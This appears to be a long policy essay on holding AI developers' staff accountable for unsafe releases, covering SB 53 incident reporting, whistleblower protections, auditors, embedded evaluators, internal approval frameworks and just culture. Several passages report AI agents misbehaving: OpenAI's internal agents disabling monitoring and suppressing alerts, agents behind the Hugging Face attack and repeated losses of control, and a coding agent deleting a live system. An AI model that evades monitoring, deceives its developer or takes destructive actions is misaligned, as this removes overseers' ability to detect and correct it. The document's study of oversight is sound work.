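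In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against 16 senior managers and 104 certified staff. These counts alone don't show whether blame moves downwards, because there are many more certified staff than senior managers. Senior managers held about 7,850 functions, so the rates would be equal if PRA-regulated firms had about 51,000 certified staff. If there were more, firms disciplined senior managers at a higher rate. The PRA thought both numbers looked low. Firms may also be reluctant to discipline the people who run them.

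Insurance or an employer's promise to pay could weaken the effect of a fine. The FCA's rules forbid firms to insure anyone against a regulatory fine or to pay one on an employee's behalf, although insurance can cover the cost of lawyers. A ban is harder to pass on, since nobody else can serve it, but an employer can raise an executive's salary in advance to compensate her for the risk. Regulators can partly counter this by requiring firms to defer bonuses and cancel them after a failure. Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay, though the PRA couldn't show that the Senior Managers regime had increased the number.

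Able people might also refuse a job in which they could be fined for a subordinate's mistake. Most firms told the PRA that the regime hadn't stopped them from recruiting the skills they needed, but some had trouble hiring from information technology and digital services, where candidates knew less about the regime and were already in high demand. AI companies would recruit from much the same group. The PRA answers that managers need only take reasonable steps, not guarantee good results. That should reassure a careful candidate if she trusts the regulator not to judge her with hindsight.

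A person who accepts the job may become too cautious instead. She gets no credit for the benefits of a safe release and all the blame for a harmful one, so she may refuse both. Judging her on how she made the decision reduces this pressure, but she may then spend her time collecting paperwork to defend herself.

### What AI law requires

AI law requires some companies to allocate responsibilities, but it puts the penalties on the companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to allocate responsibilities as part of their quality management. Signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models go further by agreeing to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or similar body, ownership of the risks to executives, and monitoring to someone such as a chief risk officer who doesn't also run the core business. They also agree to assign someone to provide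 internal or external assurance.

This resembles a bank's map of responsibilities, but no regulator approves the people named here, and the Act doesn't penalise an executive for failing to take reasonable steps. The Act's fines could apply to an individual who is herself the provider or deployer, as a self-employed developer might be.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a large developer to name the person who decides on a release, and only the developer can be penalized. New York's disclosure statement names contact people, but being a contact doesn't make someone responsible for a decision. The White House memorandum for federal agencies comes closer to identifying a responsible person, because it gives each agency's chief AI officer the decision on waivers, but it creates no special penalty for granting a bad one.

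Ordinary laws against fraud and false statements still apply to AI executives. But if a British bank recklessly used an AI model to approve loans, the responsible senior manager could be fined or banned, while the executive who released the model would, oddly, have no equivalent duty.

### A named owner and a supervisor who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming an owner for every consequential AI decision. This includes decisions made before release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because they can make a release almost inevitable. Companies already have internal approvals, but outsiders rarely learn who gave them.

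Under the proposal, the company would record before acting who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. At least one challenger would have to be a person whose pay and promotion didn't depend on going ahead. A public summary would name the owner, but the challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

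Each AI agent (a system that keeps acting on a standing instruction) would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Otherwise, an agent may keep running long after the person who started it has left.

Naming an owner doesn't add a second person to judge whether a system is safe to release. In the earlier example of five developers, the chance that at least one releases a harmful system would stay at 41%, unless being answerable made the owners more careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also propose a supervisor inside each company, with an employee's access and independent funding from a common fund that the companies pay into. The supervisor could halt actions such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with the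 power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive.

If each developer had its own independent supervisor, the effect would be the same as that of the second approver in that example, cutting the 41% to about 5%. If one equally reliable supervisor made the same judgement for all five, the figure would be about 4%, but a single mistake could then let several releases through. A supervisor who relied on the company's own tests would do worse.

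Under the proposal, a company would first publish its records, the names of those who hold each power, how long each model took to build, and how long independent checking took. It could do this without waiting for anyone else. The supervisor's power to stop would come later, through a contract that took effect once enough companies had signed, so that no company had to slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw, and that lasting supervision would need legislation.

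They draw on theories of accountability, regulation and organisations, and acknowledge that "none of these theories establishes that the proposed measures will work". Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. They give the discouraging example of the Swiss banking regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor with the power to stop a release might hesitate in the same way, particularly if the company had already announced the date.

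## How do breaches come to light?

Supervisors can't stop a release, and regulators can't penalise a breach, unless they know about it. A company may report its own breach, or an employee, an auditor, a government investigator or a victim may expose it. Nobody has counted how often each of these happens in AI, but researchers have done so for corporate fraud.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial-markets regulator, for 7%. Auditors and the regulator have a formal duty to look for fraud, and together they detected about as many cases as employees did.

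*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors and brought them unusual scrutiny. If that scrutiny caught nearly every fraud at those companies, the lower rate of discovery elsewhere indicates how many frauds normally escape. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If some frauds escaped the extra scrutiny, the normal detection rate is below a third.

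### Incidents that companies report themselves

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
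- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The office must review these reports but keeps them out of public records. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year.

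Three of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident require actual harm. If a team releases a model without its safety review and nobody gets hurt, the company has no incident to report, even if skipping the review broke its own framework. The law therefore doesn't make companies report unilateral deployment as such. The AI attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under the definition about deception.

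The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. The models themselves may also weaken monitoring. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

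A company that discovers an incident still decides for itself whether the incident meets the definition, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it doesn't. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

Other laws set shorter deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if it injures nobody.

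### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a skipped review on the day it happens. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows such a violation or danger, but she doesn't have to be right. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

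Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees a colleague bypass the release process may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but her protection would be less certain if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

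Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on whom she tells. The law covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or outside safety evaluators. That gap may already have mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, the firings could discourage employees from reporting problems to anyone.

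Retaliation is a realistic fear. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Money seems to help overcome this fear. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers. These rewards are mostly available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in industries without such rewards. SB 53 offers no reward, and even a share of a $1 million penalty would be small compensation for losing a job at a leading AI company.

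Whistleblowing may also change how a company behaves afterwards. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) uses government records of complaints by employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting wrongdoing. Compared with similar firms, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, for at least two years. Some might have improved anyway after an unusually bad period, though the comparison with similar firms reduces this concern. If the finding carries over to AI, an employee who exposes a skipped review could make the company less likely to skip another. It is less clear that this would restrain a company that thinks a delay would let a competitor overtake it.

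The European Union protects a wider group. Its general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the authorities without trying an internal channel first, and in some circumstances they can go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. But the directive protects reports about breaches of law, so someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits may have to rely on national rules.

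The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was introduced in May 2025 and was still in committee in June 2026. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor, welcomes the support of 22 groups. The committee adds that AI companies allegedly use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage current and former staff from coming forward.

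### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

An auditor can look for breaches that no employee has reported. But if the company chooses and pays her, she has a reason not to find any, since she could lose next year's contract over a bad report.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' figures, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings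 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did, so the auditors reported at most about one violation in eight. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

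This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives at random and then measured both honesty and pollution. But they introduced the changes largely as a package, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random. The factories also knew that the regulator could close them down.

Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers, which begin in 2028, look more like the old system in Gujarat, because the developer hires the independent auditor. Independence rules can stop a company from choosing an auditor it partly owns, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again. California has considered a register of AI auditors. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report their misconduct. This might help exclude dishonest auditors, but companies could still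 choose the most lenient one on the register.

A state could copy the Gujarat reforms by collecting a fee from every large developer, choosing the auditor itself and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the checks. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because few organisations can audit a frontier model and many of them already work with developers. Repeating checks seems more practical, since a second team could rerun a test for dangerous biological knowledge or confirm from dated records that a review took place before a release. But it couldn't measure whether a company "took appropriate evaluations into account" the way it could measure chimney smoke.

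### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access could expose problems that a yearly audit or a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't reveal.

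Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already each given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

By mid-October, a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

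OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks, which differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
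| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | First phase covers that run only |
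| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics think OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee who wanted to report a skipped review might reasonably stay silent. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work,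 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, which is a useful safeguard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working for four months, treats this right as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also explains the conditions under which its staff will work.

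METR has already shown that deep access can produce an unwelcome finding. From August to October, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that Anthropic treats as separate from its September pledge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". People who read only the public report would have had no good way to discover this.

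Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. The concern is reasonable because, in the racing model, the danger increases when teams learn about capabilities. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more. A government agency with its own technical staff could read the evidence without publishing it.

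Payment is also an unresolved issue. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company to invite it back. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

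*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests multiplying each hour of outside testing by two weights, one for the tester's independence and one for the tester's access to the model. Full access counts as 1 and access through the public interface alone as 0.2, though Mehta presents these values as placeholders. On that scale, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team with full access count as 1,000, while the same hours by a team with an independence weight of 0.5 and only public access count as 100. This would stop a company from presenting many hours of shallow testing as a thorough check.

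Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. For now, the evaluators seem able to offer informed criticism but not to block a release.

### Government investigators

SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect AI companies, so the office relies on what developers send. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents, but he needs some reason to start an investigation.

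California's dispute with OpenAI shows how slowly the details of a breach can come to light. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries. His complaint alleges that OpenAI supplied only a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of some external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

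No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. If Bonta is right, though, the state didn't get a clear account within about two months, even with a subpoena.

The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand documents, and fine a company that gives it misleading information. Its powers over models that a company uses only internally are less certain. Mehta describes internal deployment as one of the least governed parts of AI, and notes that internal tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. Neither of the two American federal agencies he considers can require companies to report AI incidents.

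Permanent inspectors wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American reactor, but at Davis-Besse, workers found the damage to the reactor vessel first. Inspectors need sources of information besides the company. Suppose an employee, an auditor and an inspector each have a 20% chance of exposing a breach. If their chances are independent, the breach comes to light 49% of the time. If the auditor and the inspector see only records from which the company has removed evidence of the breach, the figure falls to 20%, because only the employee can expose it.

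### Discovery by the victim

Sometimes the victim notices a breach first. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to accounts of OpenAI's technical report. A victim can inspect its own servers without the responsible company's permission, and it has good reason to complain.

But victims can bring a harm to light only if they notice it and can trace it to an AI system. Hugging Face had security staff and computer logs, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly may never learn that the employer used one. That is partly why complaints did so little to enforce New York City's law. Someone who falls ill from an engineered pathogen could not tell whether its makers used an AI model.

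Victims also find out too late to prevent the first harm. This matters most for internal deployment, where a company might run a dangerous model for months before it affects anyone outside the company. Until then, only the company's staff and the evaluators it has chosen to let in are likely to know.

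## What happens when staff act without approval?

Staff can act without approval only if the company has defined approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have all publicly described how they decide on a release, and all three normally make the decision internally.

### How leading developers approve a release

At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates then decides.

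The chief executive can also decide without the group's participation, and he or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms. The group therefore only advises, and a model could be released over its objection without anyone violating the framework. The board of directors can reverse a decision if it finds out in time. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so some of them might notice if the chief executive had overruled the group.

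OpenAI has since described checks at earlier stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement seems optional. In August the company was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework to its most capable model in September.

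OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), is separate from its Preparedness Framework and is the document that counts under California's SB 53. It requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. An investigator could later use this record to check whether anyone had weighed the evidence. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides, so a chief executive who ignored the advisory group probably wouldn't be in breach of the newer document.

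Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, experts at the company draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, must then agree on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because a company racing its rivals will find that argument tempting. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release. A release between two reports may depend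 on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies to models that reach a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without safeguards. Developers must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. The framework gives outsiders little detail about who sits on that body or who could overrule it.

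| Developer | Who prepares the case | Who reviews it | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Colleagues, and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case relies on rivals' risks | Not specified in the Risk Report procedure |
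| Google DeepMind | Staff responsible for the model | Internal governance body | The same body | Not specified |

At OpenAI, the chief executive can hardly release a model without approval, since the approval is his.

### Two edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed employees twice in 2025 for changes to its chatbot, Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt, the written instructions that the company adds to every conversation.

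In February, users who asked Grok to display its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction.

If Babuschkin's account is right, this was the unilateralist's curse inside a company.

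On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, violating its policies and bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

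xAI didn't name the person responsible, explain the motive or announce any discipline. Outsiders can't even confirm that the edit was unauthorised, and an anonymous employee is a convenient person for a company to blame. The company's own account is also rather damaging. Three months after the first incident, it was still possible for someone to get around the review, so the review was apparently a rule that people were supposed to follow and not something the software enforced.

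### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval.

Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

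OpenAI's directors seem to have found out by chance. Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, that an employee mentioned the breach to one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. Neither company has publicly said who authorised the tests, how many people they reached, or whether anyone faced consequences.

Approval after the fact is much weaker than approval in advance. By then the safety board could no longer protect the people in the test, and refusing approval would have meant declaring that a major partner had done something unsafe. Microsoft's first denial is worrying, even if it was an honest mistake, because it suggests that the company had no easily available record of which model it had given to the public.

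### Smaller breaches and AI-assisted changes

Companies sometimes disclose their own breaches. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year. It finished one round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval to six months, because it thought rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but the same company missed the deadline, judged how much this mattered and relaxed the rule.

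The same controls apply to software changes as to model releases. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after it deleted and rebuilt part of a system. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rather than the AI, because the engineer using the tool had broader permissions than expected. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

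In March the newspaper reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed parts of the report and played down AI's role in the outages. Whatever the cause, an AI agent with an engineer's permissions can do anything the engineer can, and much faster. A company that limits what its engineers can change without approval therefore has to apply the same limits to their agents.

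### Making it harder to act alone

Software companies have four common ways to stop one person from changing a live system alone, for example when an engineer wants to edit a chatbot's instructions.

- **Access limits.** She can't change the live chatbot by default. She requests permission for this task, and it expires after a few hours.
- **A second approver.** The software rejects her edit until a colleague has read and accepted it, which greatly reduces the chance of a mistake if the colleague judges independently.
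- **Logged changes.** The system records who made the edit, who approved it and when, in a place where neither of them can alter the record.
- **Staged rollout.** The new version goes to a small share of users first, and the company widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. For a service with 10 million users, a harmful edit would reach at most 100,000 people at a 1% stage.

An approval process that relies on these tools is harder to bypass than a written policy alone. These tools might have stopped the May 2025 edit to Grok, or at least required two people to agree to it.

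Developers apply some of these tools to model weights. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to require several people to approve access to weights, make that access temporary, require code review and plant fake weights as a trap for intruders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logs for unreleased weights, along with monitoring for unusual activity by insiders. But these measures mainly target theft, and a company could secure its weights well while leaving a chatbot's instructions open to hundreds of engineers.

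Safeguards against unapproved changes can fail. A hurried colleague may approve an edit without reading it, and whoever administers the locks can usually open them. For AI that could greatly accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind even chief executives and the most privileged engineers, but it does not promise to do this alone. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard then had to withstand, reasoning in part that few employees could steal a model.

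Staged rollout limits the number of people a mistake affects, but it can't undo the release of weights that anyone can download, and a single user may be enough to cause a disaster with a dangerous model. Staged rollout can also become a way around approval, so approval has to come before the first stage. Microsoft's tests in India were small, as the first stage of a rollout should be, but they reached the public before the safety board had reviewed them.

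In an emergency, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice at 3 a.m., an engineer shouldn't have to wait for a colleague to wake up and approve a fix. One solution is to let any engineer on duty restore the last approved version alone, but require two people to introduce anything new. Restoring the old version unnecessarily usually does little harm, and someone can reverse it in the morning.

### Why punishment can hide mistakes

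Logs can show that an engineer changed something, but they are less likely to show that a tester misread a result or that a reviewer approved a release without opening the report. The company often learns of these mistakes only if somebody admits them, and people are less willing to do so if they expect to lose their jobs.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found signs of this in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had more detected medication errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. A researcher who didn't know the error rates interviewed the staff and found that units differed greatly in how openly people discussed mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them.

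Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports a quarter of them, while another makes 12 and reports three-quarters. The first reports five errors and the second reports nine, so the safer unit looks almost twice as dangerous. A company that rewarded teams for having few reported incidents would reward the unit that made more errors.

Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson couldn't count the errors that nobody detected. Her explanation fits the interviews well, but the study doesn't show that less punishment would have made patients safer.

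American aviation has used limited immunity to encourage reporting since the 1970s. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up the program in 1975. A year later it handed the reports to NASA, which still runs the program, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it analyses a report, and returns a dated slip to the sender as proof of filing.

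If the FAA learns of the violation from a source other than the person's report, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she filed her report within ten days and meets the other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not have shown that she lacked the competence for her job. The FAA must also not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

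The system has received more than two million reports, so the offer does persuade people to submit them. The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to establish because flying has become safer for many reasons.

The FAA can promise leniency to pilots who report their own violations because it controls their licences. Engineers who release AI models don't have licences, and they mainly fear being punished by their employer. An AI version would therefore need the employer to promise leniency or a law to require it. Whistleblower laws protect someone who reports a violation, but they don't generally excuse her own part in it.

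Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and can choose a recipient outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. Reports about the officer can go to a director. The company promises to prevent retaliation and to respond proportionately, but this falls short of immunity for someone who reports her own mistake. AIWI, which has analysed the company's reporting rules, points out that they cover suspected breaches of the scaling policy, not every kind of misconduct.

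### An unclear line at OpenAI

A promise of leniency works only if staff can tell which conduct it covers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI, in defending the dismissals over its rules on sensitive information, said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter.

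OpenAI didn't disclose what the three AI safety researchers it fired had done. In The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, one of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him only verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and didn't specify what he had said or when. Communicating with METR was part of his job because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for raising safety concerns, which the company denies.

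Outsiders can't tell who is right, and employers have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Some will probably avoid outside evaluators, even when the company wants them to cooperate. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden communication, without discussing the three cases.

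### Just culture and deliberate releases

Just culture is a reporting rule that protects honest error and punishes recklessness and concealment. In a common version, which the safety consultant David Marx developed for American hospitals, managers console someone who made a simple slip, coach someone who took a shortcut without appreciating the risk, and punish someone who consciously ignored a serious risk. For doubtful cases, the psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person is unlikely to make the workplace safer.

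Critics object that Reason's test excuses negligence. A patient harmed by a careless nurse may not care that other nurses are careless too, and if a whole team habitually skips a safety review, the test could seem to clear every member. I think the objection has some merit where the harm could be catastrophic.

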